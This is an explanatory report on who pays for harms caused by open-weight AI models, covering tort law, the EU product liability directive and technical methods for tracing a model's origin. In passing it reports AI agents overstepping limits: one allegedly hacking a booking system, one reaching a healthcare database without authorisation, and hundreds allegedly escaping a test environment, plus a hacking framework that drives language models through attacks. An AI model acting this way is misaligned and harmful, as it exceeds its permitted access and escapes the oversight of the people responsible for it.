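# Who pays for AI harms caused by open-weight models or defunct developers

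## How an AI harm can end up with nobody to pay for it

AI liability is the question of who must pay when an AI system causes a loss. Ordinarily, the injured party sues whoever is at fault, and that person or firm, or an insurer, pays. This works only if the injured party can name the defendant, bring them before a court and collect from them. With AI, these conditions can easily fail. Some developers publish models that anyone may copy and alter, and those who alter them range from large corporations to pseudonymous individuals. Some of them will have no money, or will no longer exist, by the time anyone sues.

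Depending on the rule in force, the loss may then stay with the victim or pass to the other firms involved, an insurer, taxpayers or the industry as a whole. Current proposals include liability for every developer in the chain, compulsory insurance, pools in which an industry's surviving firms cover a failed one, and public trust funds. The United States has long faced the same problem with hazardous waste and oil spills. Its Superfund programme deals with hazardous waste sites, including those whose polluters have vanished, and its Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays for oil spills when the spiller does not.

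### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

An AI model like those behind chatbots consists mostly of its weights, billions of numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access through a website or an API, which lets other programs send requests and receive answers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, then run and modify it outside the developer's control.

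*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that once a developer has released a model's weights, it can stop further downloads with the help of the sites that distribute the file, but it cannot revoke the copies people already have, and those people can pass them on. Licence terms that forbid harmful uses are hard to enforce and easy to ignore. Limits on who may download the weights have the same weakness. Meta offered the weights of LLaMA 1 only to approved researchers, but they became effectively public in March 2023.

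Anyone who has a model's weights can change them. The most common method is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, such as medical notes. People also merge the weights of several models into one, or use distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate the answers of an existing one. Each method produces a derivative model. Fine-tuning can make a model better at a useful job, but it can also remove the refusals that the original developer trained in. Some developers of closed models also let customers fine-tune them, but these developers decide which changes to allow and can withdraw the service.

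Kapoor and colleagues note that the developer of an open-weight model does not, by default, see how people use it, whether they run it on a personal computer, on rented cloud machines or through a company that specialises in hosting models. Specialised hosts know which models they are running, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with them, but this would not cover copies on private machines. The lack of monitoring matters after an accident because usage logs are often the best evidence of which model did what and on whose instructions.

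### From base developer to user

Five or more parties may be involved between the first training run and the person harmed. The base developer trains the original model and releases it. A fine-tuner downloads the weights and produces a derivative. A host runs the derivative on its servers. A deployer builds a product around it and supplies it to customers, and a user gives the product instructions. One firm may fill several of these roles, and a merged model may have more than one base developer.

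Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, call anyone who modifies another party's model a downstream developer. These developers are numerous and spread around the world, and they add risk by making a model more capable or by weakening its safeguards. Even a legitimate improvement, made with no intent to harm, can make a model more dangerous. The downstream developer may know too little about the underlying model to spot the danger, and the base developer cannot foresee every change others will make. When something goes wrong, each can plausibly argue that the other should have prevented it.

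The growing use of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in other software by themselves, makes it more urgent to decide who is responsible for harm. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, responsibility can fall on the model's maker, the cloud provider, the firm that customised and deployed the agent and the user who gave it the task. Open models make it harder to divide responsibility among them. Even a trivial request can raise the question of who is responsible. In Australia, a man asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else.

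### The terms of liability

Lawyers have settled words for the different ways of dividing a loss, and the proposals for AI borrow them.

- *Negligence* is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care.
- *Strict liability* is liability for harm a party causes, whether or not that party was careless.
- *Several liability* means that each defendant owes only its own share, so the victim loses any share that nobody can collect.
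- *Joint and several liability* means that the victim may collect the whole sum from any one of the liable defendants.
- *Contribution* is the claim that a defendant who has paid more than its share then has against the others who are liable.
- A *judgment-proof* party is one that cannot pay the full damages it owes.
- An *orphan share* is the part of a cost that in fairness belongs to parties that are insolvent or defunct.
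- A *liability limit* is a statutory ceiling on what a responsible party must pay for one incident.
- A *trust fund* is a public fund, usually with an industry levy as its income, that pays costs first and then tries to recover them from those liable.
- A *residual liability pool* is an arrangement under which the other firms in an industry pay what a failed firm cannot.

The term "orphan share" usually excludes the shares of parties who are unknown or out of reach, although those shares may be just as hard to collect.

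### An accident with three firms at fault

A hypothetical accident lets us compare the rules using the same figures. Firm A publishes a model's open weights, firm B fine-tunes them, and firm C supplies a hospital with an AI agent that runs on B's model. The agent corrupts the hospital's records. The losses total $100m, of which $85m is the cost of restoring the records and the hospital's other losses, and $15m is what public agencies spend on the emergency. A court finds A 30% at fault, B 50% and C 20%. For simplicity, the example assigns no fault to the cloud host, the hospital's staff or an outside attacker. B has dissolved and left no assets, but A and C are solvent.

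| Party | Role | Fault | Share of the loss | Paid under several liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Base developer | 30% | $30m | $30m |
| B | Fine-tuner | 50% | $50m | $0 |
| C | Deployer | 20% | $20m | $20m |
| Total | | 100% | $100m | $50m |

Under several liability, B's $50m orphan share is never recovered. If the money from A and C covers the same proportion of each kind of loss, the hospital remains $42.5m short and the agencies $7.5m short. Under joint and several liability, the victims could collect the full $100m from A alone. A would then have a contribution claim against C and a worthless one against B.

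Nobody has documented this exact accident, but an AI agent acting without human control in a health system is a realistic possibility. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups allege that such an agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database. The groups are suing five large AI companies and seek a court order but no damages.

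### Four situations that leave a share unpaid

B is the simplest case, a modifier with no money. The same can happen with a closed model, since a start-up that sells a customised version can go bankrupt just as B did (a later section explains why firms that cannot pay take too little care). But the closed developer remains. It runs the customised model on its own servers, so it should have the start-up's name, some record of use and the power to switch the model off. With open weights, there may also be a modifier whom nobody can identify. Someone can download a model, strip out its safeguards at home and upload the result under an invented name without anyone else ever learning who did it.

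The base developer may also have dissolved while its weights still circulate, a problem specific to open weights. When a closed developer shuts down, old claims may go unpaid, but its servers stop too, and if a buyer keeps the model running, victims of new harms can sue the buyer. Published weights keep working on other people's machines, so a model can cause its first serious loss years after its developer has closed. This is inferred from the fact that nobody can recall the copies, not from a known bankruptcy. In the hospital case, if both A and B were gone, C would still owe only its $20m under several liability, and $80m would go uncollected.

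A solvent, well-known developer can still never pay if it is abroad. A victim who wins at home must find the developer's assets there or persuade a court in the developer's country to enforce the judgment. This can also happen with closed models, but a closed developer with local customers has local revenue that a court or regulator can act on, while someone who gives weights away may have no business in the victim's country. If A were out of reach in this way, the hospital case would again be $80m short, although A's $30m would not be an orphan share in the usual sense.

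The nearest documented parallel is Artex, a hacking framework that directs a language model of the user's choice through the steps of an attack. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*, reported that a Chinese engineer using the account name Autumn-27 published the code on GitHub in August 2026. After attackers used it on South Korean banks, the engineer denied any responsibility for their crimes and took the code down. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026), the engineer said there would be no further public versions or support. By then other people had altered and archived copies, as they would with published model weights, and the FBI expected these copies to keep the tool available.

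Sometimes nobody can tie a harm to a particular model, and this nearly happened with the Korean bank attacks. *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026) reported that experts were still describing the attacker as unidentified as late as 7 October. The security firm CrowdStrike then worked out which models were used, because the attacker had left folders of working files exposed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026), which relays the news site BleepingComputer, the files showed Artex running mainly on a model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. The attacker had also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but had run some of its sessions on two other companies' models, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) lists Claude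 among the attacker's tools, but it is harder to say whether a Claude model, rather than the Claude Code tool, did any of the damage.

A more careful attacker with a downloaded model would have left far less evidence. Investigators have a better start with closed models because the developer has logs, but logs don't guarantee an answer. The hacker who attacked the Korean banks probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller, not as a direct customer of the developer. Plaintiffs represented by Platkin LLP allege that when hundreds of OpenAI's own agents escaped their test environment in July 2026, OpenAI did not notice for days. Technical tests can sometimes fill the gap by linking a derivative model to its origin. In the hospital case, C would know which file it had installed, but that alone might not prove whose weights B had started from. Without that proof, the victims could count only on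 C's $20m.

### Harm on record, and the few claims for damages

Open models are used in real attacks. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. The agency attributed the attackers' low costs to hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It named Artex as the framework drawing the most attention. It also found that attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw.

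The FBI's alert of 13 November supports the same conclusion. Greig reports that most of the attacker-controlled copies of Artex the bureau analysed ran Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, which attackers liked because it was capable, cheap and had no visible safeguards against requests disguised as security testing. According to the text of the alert in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the attackers took the data of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial firms, and healthcare is among the sectors under attack.

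An attacker who used a model with public weights did not necessarily download them. The hacker in the Korean bank case seems to have reached the model through a reseller, and could perhaps have done the same with a closed model. The NCSC mentions both open models and illicit resale without dividing the blame between them. The record therefore supports the claim that open models make attacks cheaper and more common, but it is much weaker evidence that a given victim would have been safe if a given developer had kept its weights private. A damages claim against that developer would probably need to show something like this.

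Victims have so far looked mostly to other defendants. According to Edaily's *신한은행 개인정보유출 피해 고객, 집단 손배소 추진* (2026), a Korean news report, customers of Shinhan Bank were preparing a group claim against the bank for the distress of having their data exposed, before any of it had led to fraud. 조 (2026) explained in *은행권 '해킹 피해'에 집단소송 움직임…1인당 배상액 얼마나* that Korean law lets victims of a data leak claim statutory damages without proving a specific loss. The bank is an understandable choice of defendant because it held the data, is easy to find, and can pay.

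Developers of closed models face many more suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) covers thirteen complaints against the company, eight from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs. Part of the difference must come from ChatGPT's enormous number of users, and part probably comes from those users knowing which company to sue.

Very few documented harms have led to a damages claim against the developer of an open-weight model. The clearest example is a suit against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports that three Tennessee teenagers first sued Elon Musk's AI company over sexual images that abusers had made from their photographs. In July 2026 they added Stability AI, alleging that the app on one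 perpetrator's phone relied on its image tools. They allege negligence and defective design, among other claims, and want damages and stronger safeguards. Lieff Cabraser, a law firm for the plaintiffs, describes a separate nationwide class for people whose childhood photographs were used to make such images in apps built on Stability AI's models.

The argument depends on what the company did before release. According to CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*, the plaintiffs say Stability AI knew that the training data of its first version contained abuse images, strengthened the safeguards in version 2, and then loosened them after users complained. Michigan Public reports that researchers found a later version produced a higher proportion of explicit content than version 2. Stability AI says that safety is a priority and that it has put robust safeguards in place.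 The plaintiffs' theory extends liability beyond the app to the company that released the weights. Stability AI is therefore in roughly the same position as A in the hospital case, as a firm the victims can name but at least one step removed from the person who did the harm.

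## What a victim can claim today from whoever released the weights

The Tennessee teenagers suing Stability AI rely mainly on negligence and defective design. Both fall under tort law, the mostly judge-made state law that lets people recover for an injury without having had a contract with whoever caused it. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026) that tort law will largely govern advanced AI until governments regulate it more closely.

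### Duty and breach

To win a negligence claim, a victim must prove that the releaser owed them a duty of reasonable care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused the harm, and that courts award damages for harm of that kind. The next section covers causation, which is often the hardest part to prove when the weights are public.

Duty is usually easier to establish. Courts often follow the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American tort law, under which anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has to take reasonable care. This applies even if the victim never dealt with the releaser or the releaser charged nothing. Ramakrishnan concludes that the duty covers the open release of a model whatever the releaser's motives, unless a court makes an exception on policy grounds.

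Because the ordinary duty is limited to physical harm, a patient who got the wrong drug because of a corrupted record could rely on it, but the hospital's own $85m is mainly a financial loss. American courts usually refuse negligence damages for financial loss alone, leaving the parties to whatever contract they made. *Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) dates the courts' preference for contract law in software cases to the mid-1990s. Firm A has no contract with the hospital, so unless a court treats the corrupted records as damaged property, the hospital's realistic claim is against C, which supplied the agent. The agencies may also be unable to recover their $15m, since many courts don't let public bodies recover the cost of an emergency response unless a statute allows it. The example's figures assume a court would award both kinds of loss.

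Ramakrishnan wants courts to relax this limit by extending the duty to economic and emotional injury where a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. An agent that wrecks a hospital's records might qualify, since a person who did the same on purpose would be committing a crime.

Breach depends on what a reasonably careful developer would have done. The victims' lawyers would ask what tests A ran before release, whether it knew how cheaply a fine-tuner could remove the safeguards, and why it published the weights instead of offering access through an API. According to Ramakrishnan, a developer that picks the riskier way of releasing a model without adequate reason is more likely to lose. But good reasons count in its favour, including benefits to other people. A jury in a negligence case can consider that researchers and small firms gain from free weights, even if A earns nothing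 from them. Under strict liability, A would owe damages even if it had good reasons for the release.

The plaintiffs allege that Stability AI loosened its own safeguards. If they can prove it, they can establish breach by persuading a jury that dropping a precaution the company already had was careless, without having to show that publishing an image model is careless in itself.

Most victims won't have such a history, so Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction rule. It would let a plaintiff reach the jury without further proof of carelessness when a model behaves like a criminal or plainly fails legitimate expectations of safety. The rule would help most against a closed developer. With open weights, A's lawyers would answer that the model worked properly until B changed it, and the victim would again have to argue over whose work caused the failure.

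### When someone else did the damage

A releaser can nearly always blame someone who acted later. In the hospital case this is B, whose fine-tuning was careless but not criminal. Courts seldom excuse one careless party because a later party was careless too, provided that the later conduct was foreseeable. Fine-tuning is hard to call unforeseeable, since people publish weights partly so that others can fine-tune them. A court would therefore probably divide fault much as in the example.

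Whoever released the weights has a stronger defence if a criminal deliberately used the model to cause harm, but someone else's crime is not a complete defence. Under an older version of the Restatement, the crime does not prevent liability if its likelihood is part of what made the defendant's conduct careless. Ramakrishnan cites *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which Florida's Supreme Court recognised that an organisation holding anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. He argues from this that a developer that guards its weights badly may be liable for what a thief does with them. He notes that courts sometimes excuse defendants because of criminal misuse, but often do not when someone stole a dangerous thing and the harm was highly foreseeable and especially severe.

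Unlike a developer whose weights are stolen, one that publishes them has deliberately made them available to criminals, so it can hardly say that it did not expect criminals to have them. But it has also supplied a general tool that most people use lawfully, and courts have often protected the makers of such tools. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that handgun makers owed no duty of care in their marketing and distribution to people shot with illegally obtained guns, partly because the makers were remote from the shooters. A model that is mostly useful for writing and programming looks more like the handgun than the anthrax. The comparison with anthrax becomes much stronger if the developer's own tests showed that the model could break into company networks unaided.

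Courts judge foreseeability as of the release date, so the British and American warnings of November 2026, which link open models to a wave of cheap attacks, will count more against a developer that publishes weights in 2027 than against one that did so in 2024.

### Why the licence does not settle the matter

The licences on open-weight models usually disclaim liability. Choi describes how such broad disclaimers have left people with little or no remedy for harm done by software. But a disclaimer works by agreement. B accepted A's terms when it downloaded the weights, so it would struggle to sue A over faults in them. A patient in the hospital or a customer of a hacked bank never agreed to those terms and so gave up no claim.

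The hospital never accepted A's licence, but it signed a contract with C that may cap what C owes. The contract may also protect C's suppliers, in which case the hospital could have given up its claim against A without knowing A's name.

Licences can also shift a loss from one firm to another after the victim has been paid. Meta's licence for its Llama models requires the user to indemnify Meta for whatever outsiders recover from it because of that user's activities. If A had such a clause and C had accepted it, A could pay the victims its $30m and then try to collect the money from C, though the same promise from B would be worthless.

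### Products liability and the commercial test

Products liability is the branch of tort law for people hurt by defective goods. Lawyers often call it strict liability, though Ramakrishnan notes that the usual test for a defective design, which compares its risks with its benefits, comes close to negligence. Products liability can still help a victim. In California, once the plaintiff proves that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, the defendant must prove that its benefits outweigh its risks, whereas in a negligence case the plaintiff must prove carelessness.

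Courts have not settled whether AI models are products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which Ramakrishnan calls the first major tort suit about modern chatbots, a federal trial court in Florida held that the chatbot was a product and declined to dismiss the claim on that ground. Courts have also split over ordinary software. A Missouri appeals court treated the Lyft app as a product in 2025, while a California trial court held in 2023 that social media platforms were not products. *Garcia* helps victims, but it is an early ruling by one trial judge about a chatbot run as a commercial service, and it does not decide whether a file of weights is a product.

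Even if a model is a product, products liability applies only to those in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer who publishes a model without testing it properly and a teenager who downloads a copy, which then induces the teenager to self-harm. He thinks products liability arguably applies if the developer released the model for commercial advantage, though this is not entirely clear. For example, a company that sells cloud computing gains if the models people run on it are free. The Restatement supports this reading because its commercial distributors include those who give products away to promote some other commercial activity. If the developer had no commercial motive, products liability almost certainly does not apply, but the victim can bring a negligence claim in either case.

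A technology company could thus face a claim that a university would not face for releasing the same file. A victim would also have to prove the developer's motive, which may be hard if the developer has closed and its records are gone. Courts could drop the commercial requirement, but Ramakrishnan warns that this would expose hobbyists. Products liability extends to everyone in the chain of distribution, so a hobbyist who downloaded the defective model and put it in a free app would be liable even without having been careless. Courts could then make an exception for hobbyists, but that would make the law somewhat less predictable.

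He also worries that calling a model a product directs a jury's attention to the finished object. Training produces a model's weights by automated trial and error, and nobody designs them one by one. If the complaint is that the developer did too little testing, asking jurors to compare the model with "an alternative design" is a roundabout way to address it. The complaint against A in the hospital case would probably be of this kind.

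### Charity as a defence

People who give software away have largely escaped tort claims in practice, but law professor Bryan Choi argues that they have no good claim to a special exemption. *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi 2026) criticises the tacit assumption that the open-source label brings immunity. Much of the dispute over open models has been about whether they deserve that label, which Choi thinks is beside the point because liability should not depend on openness. He argues that the supposed exemption rests on charitable immunity, an old doctrine that protected charities, including hospitals, from suits by people they had carelessly injured. Most American courts abandoned the doctrine during the twentieth century, and a generous motive and a large public benefit do not remove the ordinary reasons for requiring care.

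Choi's 2025 article compares donated code to donated food and blood. Spoiled food can make someone just as ill when it is given away as when it is sold, and at common law giving it away did not affect liability. Legislatures later gave donors partial protection. A 1996 federal statute shields good-faith food donors from liability except for gross negligence or intentional misconduct. Most states treat supplying blood as a service, which removes strict liability for contaminated blood but leaves blood banks liable for negligence. Choi would apply a similar framework to donated code, with separate rules for donors and for what he calls code banks, and some protection for speech.

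The best argument for sparing open-source developers from liability is that they keep almost none of the value they create. A company that sells software can raise its price to cover lawsuits, but a volunteer who gives it away cannot, and the simplest way for the volunteer to avoid being sued is to stop. The loss could be large. Choi himself cites audits that found open-source code in up to 96% of commercial and government software, and an estimate that about 7 million of 11.8 million open-source projects have a single maintainer. Defenders can add that the company that builds a product on free code knows what the product is for, earns money from it and is better placed to test it. The Biden administration adopted this view in its 2023 cybersecurity strategy, which called for holding careless software vendors liable, but not the open-source developers whose components they use.

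Choi replies that leaving everything to vendors is impractical because they cannot inspect all the code they depend on. He also sees no obvious reason why open-source developers would always be the wrong people to prevent a defect.

The argument about volunteers is strong for a person who shares a small fine-tune from home, but much weaker for the developer of a base model. Few individuals have the money and staff to train a capable base model from scratch, and an organisation that can afford to do so can usually afford to test the result. Negligence law requires only reasonable care, so a careful donor should win, though a small one may not be able to pay for the defence. The argument about vendors is also much weaker when the vendor cannot see what went wrong earlier. C could test its agent on hospital records but could not repeat A's safety work. If the law exempted A altogether, nobody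 would pay A's $30m share either.

### The new European rule

Different rules apply in the European Union from 9 December 2026, when the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive. A manufacturer is strictly liable to people harmed by its defective product, subject to certain defences. The new directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers.

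The directive clearly covers C's finished agent, but whether it covers a bare file of weights is less certain. It excludes information as such, including "the mere source code of software", and a releaser could argue that weights resemble source code. A victim would reply that weights function when a computer runs them, and that a component can be any item, tangible or not, integrated into a product. If the victim is right, A could be liable as the maker of a defective component, but only if it supplied the weights commercially.

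Free and open-source software falls outside the directive if its developer produced or supplied it outside a commercial activity. Publishing on an open repository is not commercial in itself, and non-profit organisations are normally exempt too. Charging for the software makes the supply commercial. So does taking users' personal data in exchange for it, unless the data is used only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. But a product that a business supplies free can also be covered. Januschewsky, an Austrian business owner who develops his own apps, doubts in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) that a free tool on his company's website would be exempt, though he isn't sure. A large company that publishes weights to win customers for its paid services is in a similar position.

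Some open-weight licences forbid particular uses, so they may not fit the directive's description of open-source software as software that anyone is free to run and change. This probably makes little difference, because a releaser who is not engaged in commercial activity has not placed a product on the market, which is itself a defence. Choi would presumably approve of how little the open-source label matters, but not of exempting people because they gave something away.

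Under the EU directive, a manufacturer that integrates free software from a non-commercial source can be liable for the software's defects, and the original developer cannot. If A had been a university publishing for research, an injured patient could claim from C for a fault that came entirely from A's training, and C would have no claim against A under the directive. Businesses liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. A small software maker can agree in advance with the firm using its component that the firm will not seek reimbursement from it, but this does not limit the victim's claim.

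### Modified models under the directive

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. Where product safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the first manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes the hazard, creates a new one or increases the risk. Removing a model's safeguards could easily meet both conditions. Routine fine-tuning for medical vocabulary might meet neither, especially if A's risk assessment had expected it.

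A modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This defence makes sense for a refurbished washing machine, but fine-tuning can adjust weights throughout a model, so B would struggle to identify an unaffected part that contained the defect.

A's position depends on the meaning of "control". A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It loses this defence if the defect came from a substantial modification within its control, which includes modifications by others that it authorised or consented to. An open licence gives everyone permission to modify. Read literally, the rule could therefore make A responsible for B's changes. B might then not count as a manufacturer on the basis of those changes, though it could still count as one because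 it developed its own product. Under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer does not consent to a third party's component merely by making it technically possible to add one or by failing to forbid it. This helps A somewhat, but a written licence to modify goes further. Courts will have to decide, and they may be reluctant to hold a developer liable for changes made by strangers it never knew about.

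### Who can claim, and what happens when nobody can pay

A victim who proves a defect is in some ways better off in Europe than in the United States. There, the releaser cannot reduce its liability to the victim by blaming a third party, such as a hacker who exploited a weakness in the product. It also cannot limit or exclude that liability by contract. Courts can also order companies to disclose evidence and must sometimes presume a defect or a causal link.

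If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. Distributors and some online marketplaces become liable if they fail to identify a responsible business in the EU within a month of the victim's request. These rules could help victims when the developer is abroad, but if users download the weights directly, there may be no importer able to pay.

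The directive's biggest limitation is that it compensates only individuals, not organisations, and only for certain kinds of harm. They can claim for death, personal injury including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Privacy violations and purely financial losses do not qualify by themselves. A patient whose treatment went wrong could claim, but a bank customer whose data leaked could not do so on that ground alone. The hospital could not recover any of its $85m under the directive, and the agencies could not recover their $15m. The hospital would have to rely on other national laws on contract and fault, which remain available.

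The directive allows member states to compensate victims when no one can be held liable under it, or when those liable "are insolvent or have ceased to exist". States may use existing compensation schemes for the sector or create new ones, "preferably not funded by public revenue". The wording is broad enough to cover victims of an exempt releaser or an unknown modifier, as well as victims of a bankrupt firm. But no state has to set up a scheme, and a scheme under this provision would compensate people, not hospitals or public agencies.

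A victim also generally loses the right to compensation ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years where an injury was slow to appear. Weights can circulate for longer than that. A new period starts when somebody supplies a substantially modified version, so the victim can still claim against the modifier, but this does not help if the modifier has no money.

### How far the member states have got

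Each member state has to pass its own law to put a directive into effect. *EU Product Liability Directive*, a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, reports that Hungary adopted its law in December 2025, Lithuania in June 2026 and Croatia in July 2026, and that twelve other states had prepared drafts. Baird (2026) gave the same count in September. Germany was one of the twelve, but the Bundestag has since passed its law, on 8 October, and it was officially published on 27 October. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that the German law covers AI systems and keeps the exemption for non-commercial open-source software.

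At least four of the 27 states therefore have a law in place, and others may have finished since the September count. Januschewsky found that, as of 4 December, Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament after consultation on a ministry's draft ended on 12 November. Victims generally cannot sue a private company directly under a directive that their country has failed to implement. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, and the state itself may owe compensation for the delay.

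The start date will also exclude many models already in circulation from the new rules. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), a correction published in May, confirms that these rules apply only to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules, under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. If A first released its weights in 2025, it would probably stay under the old rules, while a substantially modified version that B supplied in 2027 would fall under the new ones.

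The EU withdrew its draft of a separate AI liability law in 2025 after critics called it premature. Discussions have reportedly resumed, according to heise online's *Schäden durch KI* (September 2026).

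## Tracing a harm to a model and its makers

For every claim described so far, the victim has to connect the harm to a model, connect that model to the firm being sued, and prove that the firm's conduct contributed to the harm. Evidence on one of these points may not help prove the others. In the hospital case, proof that the agent's file descends from A's model would not show that A's conduct contributed to the damage, which might have come from B's careless fine-tuning or from the way C connected the agent to the hospital's systems.

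### Which model produced the output

Researchers can identify a model from its text or from its answers to chosen questions. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) describes several such methods. One, LLMmap, trains a classifier on models' replies to factual questions, safety-related requests and prompts in mixed languages. Another sends the same requests to an online service and a known model, then compares the distributions of their answers. These methods need either a lot of text or a running service to query, and a bank attacked with a model run on a private machine may have neither.

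A watermark is a statistical mark hidden in the text itself. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In a common design, the software that chooses each token uses a secret key to favour some tokens slightly. Anyone with the key can then count the favoured tokens and find more of them than chance would produce. According to *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic has embedded watermarks in text from the Claude models it has released since August 2026.

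Adding a watermark during text generation suits a closed developer, which runs the software itself. Anyone who downloads open weights can skip that step, so researchers have tried to build the watermark into the weights. *OpenMarkX* (2025) reports detecting 92% of marked text at a setting that wrongly flags 1% of other text. After 1,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics problems, the detection rate was 37% at best, and older methods did worse. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) found that none of the watermarks it tested lasted when researchers fine-tuned a model for a particular subject and then checked its answers on that subject. That test matters to a court because people use a medical fine-tune for medical work. An agent that corrupts records may also leave little text except short commands, in which even an intact watermark is hard to detect.

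### Which base model it came from

Investigators can also test whether one model descends from another. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) proposes a method that requires only the ability to send prompts to the models. Investigators send the suspect model and its possible parent the same few thousand short, random prompts and record the first token of each reply. The similarity score is the share of prompts for which the two first tokens match.

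Unrelated models also agree some of the time, so the investigators compare that score with how often the suspect agrees with control models that cannot be its ancestors. They conclude that the suspect descends from the candidate only if it agrees with the candidate more often than with any control, by more than chance would explain. Suppose B's model agrees with A's on 45% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 30%. That gap is about twelve times its standard error, so luck in the choice of prompts cannot account for it.

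Across more than 600 public models, the test found 80–90% of the true parent relationships, and 90–95% of the parents it named were correct. When the researchers named a suspected parent model in advance, as a plaintiff suing its developer would, almost every match was correct.

Nikolić and colleagues note that two medical models built independently may still match, because models that learned from similar texts may give similar answers. The choice of controls therefore matters a great deal. When the study used only four controls, picked at random from a varied collection of models, fewer than 10% of the matches were correct. To test B's hospital model fairly, investigators would need other medical models among the controls. The largest models in the study had 4 billion parameters, and the researchers assumed that nobody was trying to disguise a model's origin.

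If investigators have the file, as C does, they can compare the weights directly. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so a derivative stays very close to its parent. Bin Adil and Aamir (*modelDNA*, 2026) sampled a small part of each file. A compressed copy of one model had a similarity score of 0.998 with its parent and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape. In their main test, the software found the right parent for all 13 derivatives and made no false match among 107 unrelated pairs. They describe this as "no errors at this scale". Even if the 107 pairs were independent trials, a false-match rate of nearly 3% could have produced the same result.

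The same software can estimate the proportions in which a merged model combines its parents. For one merge with published proportions of 36%, 34% and 30%, it estimated 37%, 35% and 29%. These figures measure how much of each parent's weights went into the merge, not each parent's share of fault, since the parent with the smallest proportion could be the one that made the model dangerous. The estimate also depends on the list of candidate models. When that list omitted a model's true parent, the software assigned 44% to a more distant ancestor.

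These tests matter because more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, list no parent model. But a match with A's base model does not identify B, because every other fine-tune of A's model has the same base. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) treats telling these fine-tunes apart as a further problem, beyond separating them from unrelated models or from other models in the same series.

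### Planted fingerprints and distilled models

A developer can prepare for disputes by planting a fingerprint in a model before release. The developer trains the model to answer a secret prompt with a fixed, unusual reply. If a suspect model later gives that reply to the same prompt, it probably descends from the original. *FPEdit* (2025) reports a false positive rate of zero for its secret prompts.

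Studies disagree about how well fingerprints survive later changes. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) found that most of its marked models kept their fingerprints after further training, including on medical conversations. In *FPEdit*, the fingerprint became less likely to survive as researchers merged in more of an unmarked model. *DNF* (2026) found that an established method, Instructional Fingerprinting, still worked every time after further fine-tuning and held up fairly well under merging, while another method fell to zero. But *KinGuard* (2026) tested a version of Instructional Fingerprinting and found it unreliable after fine-tuning and quickly lost in merging. Each paper also introduced its own fingerprint, which did well in that paper's tests. Survival evidently depends on the model and the kind of training, so a rate from one experiment may not apply to B's model.

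Distillation is harder to trace because the new model inherits none of the old one's weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), another study of weight-based tests, counts distilled models as unrelated to the models they learned from, and Bin Adil and Aamir call distillation "invisible" to every weight-based method.

Chang and colleagues found a way to detect whether a model was trained on a teacher model's answers when those answers carried a watermark. They collect text from the suspect model, along with text the teacher generates using the real secret key and many decoy keys. For each collection, they calculate how a small separate model would have to change to produce that text, then remove the changes that ordinary, unwatermarked models have in common. They rank the keys by how closely the direction of each key's change matches the suspect's. If the real key ranks above 999 decoys, the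 probability of that happening by chance is one in a thousand.

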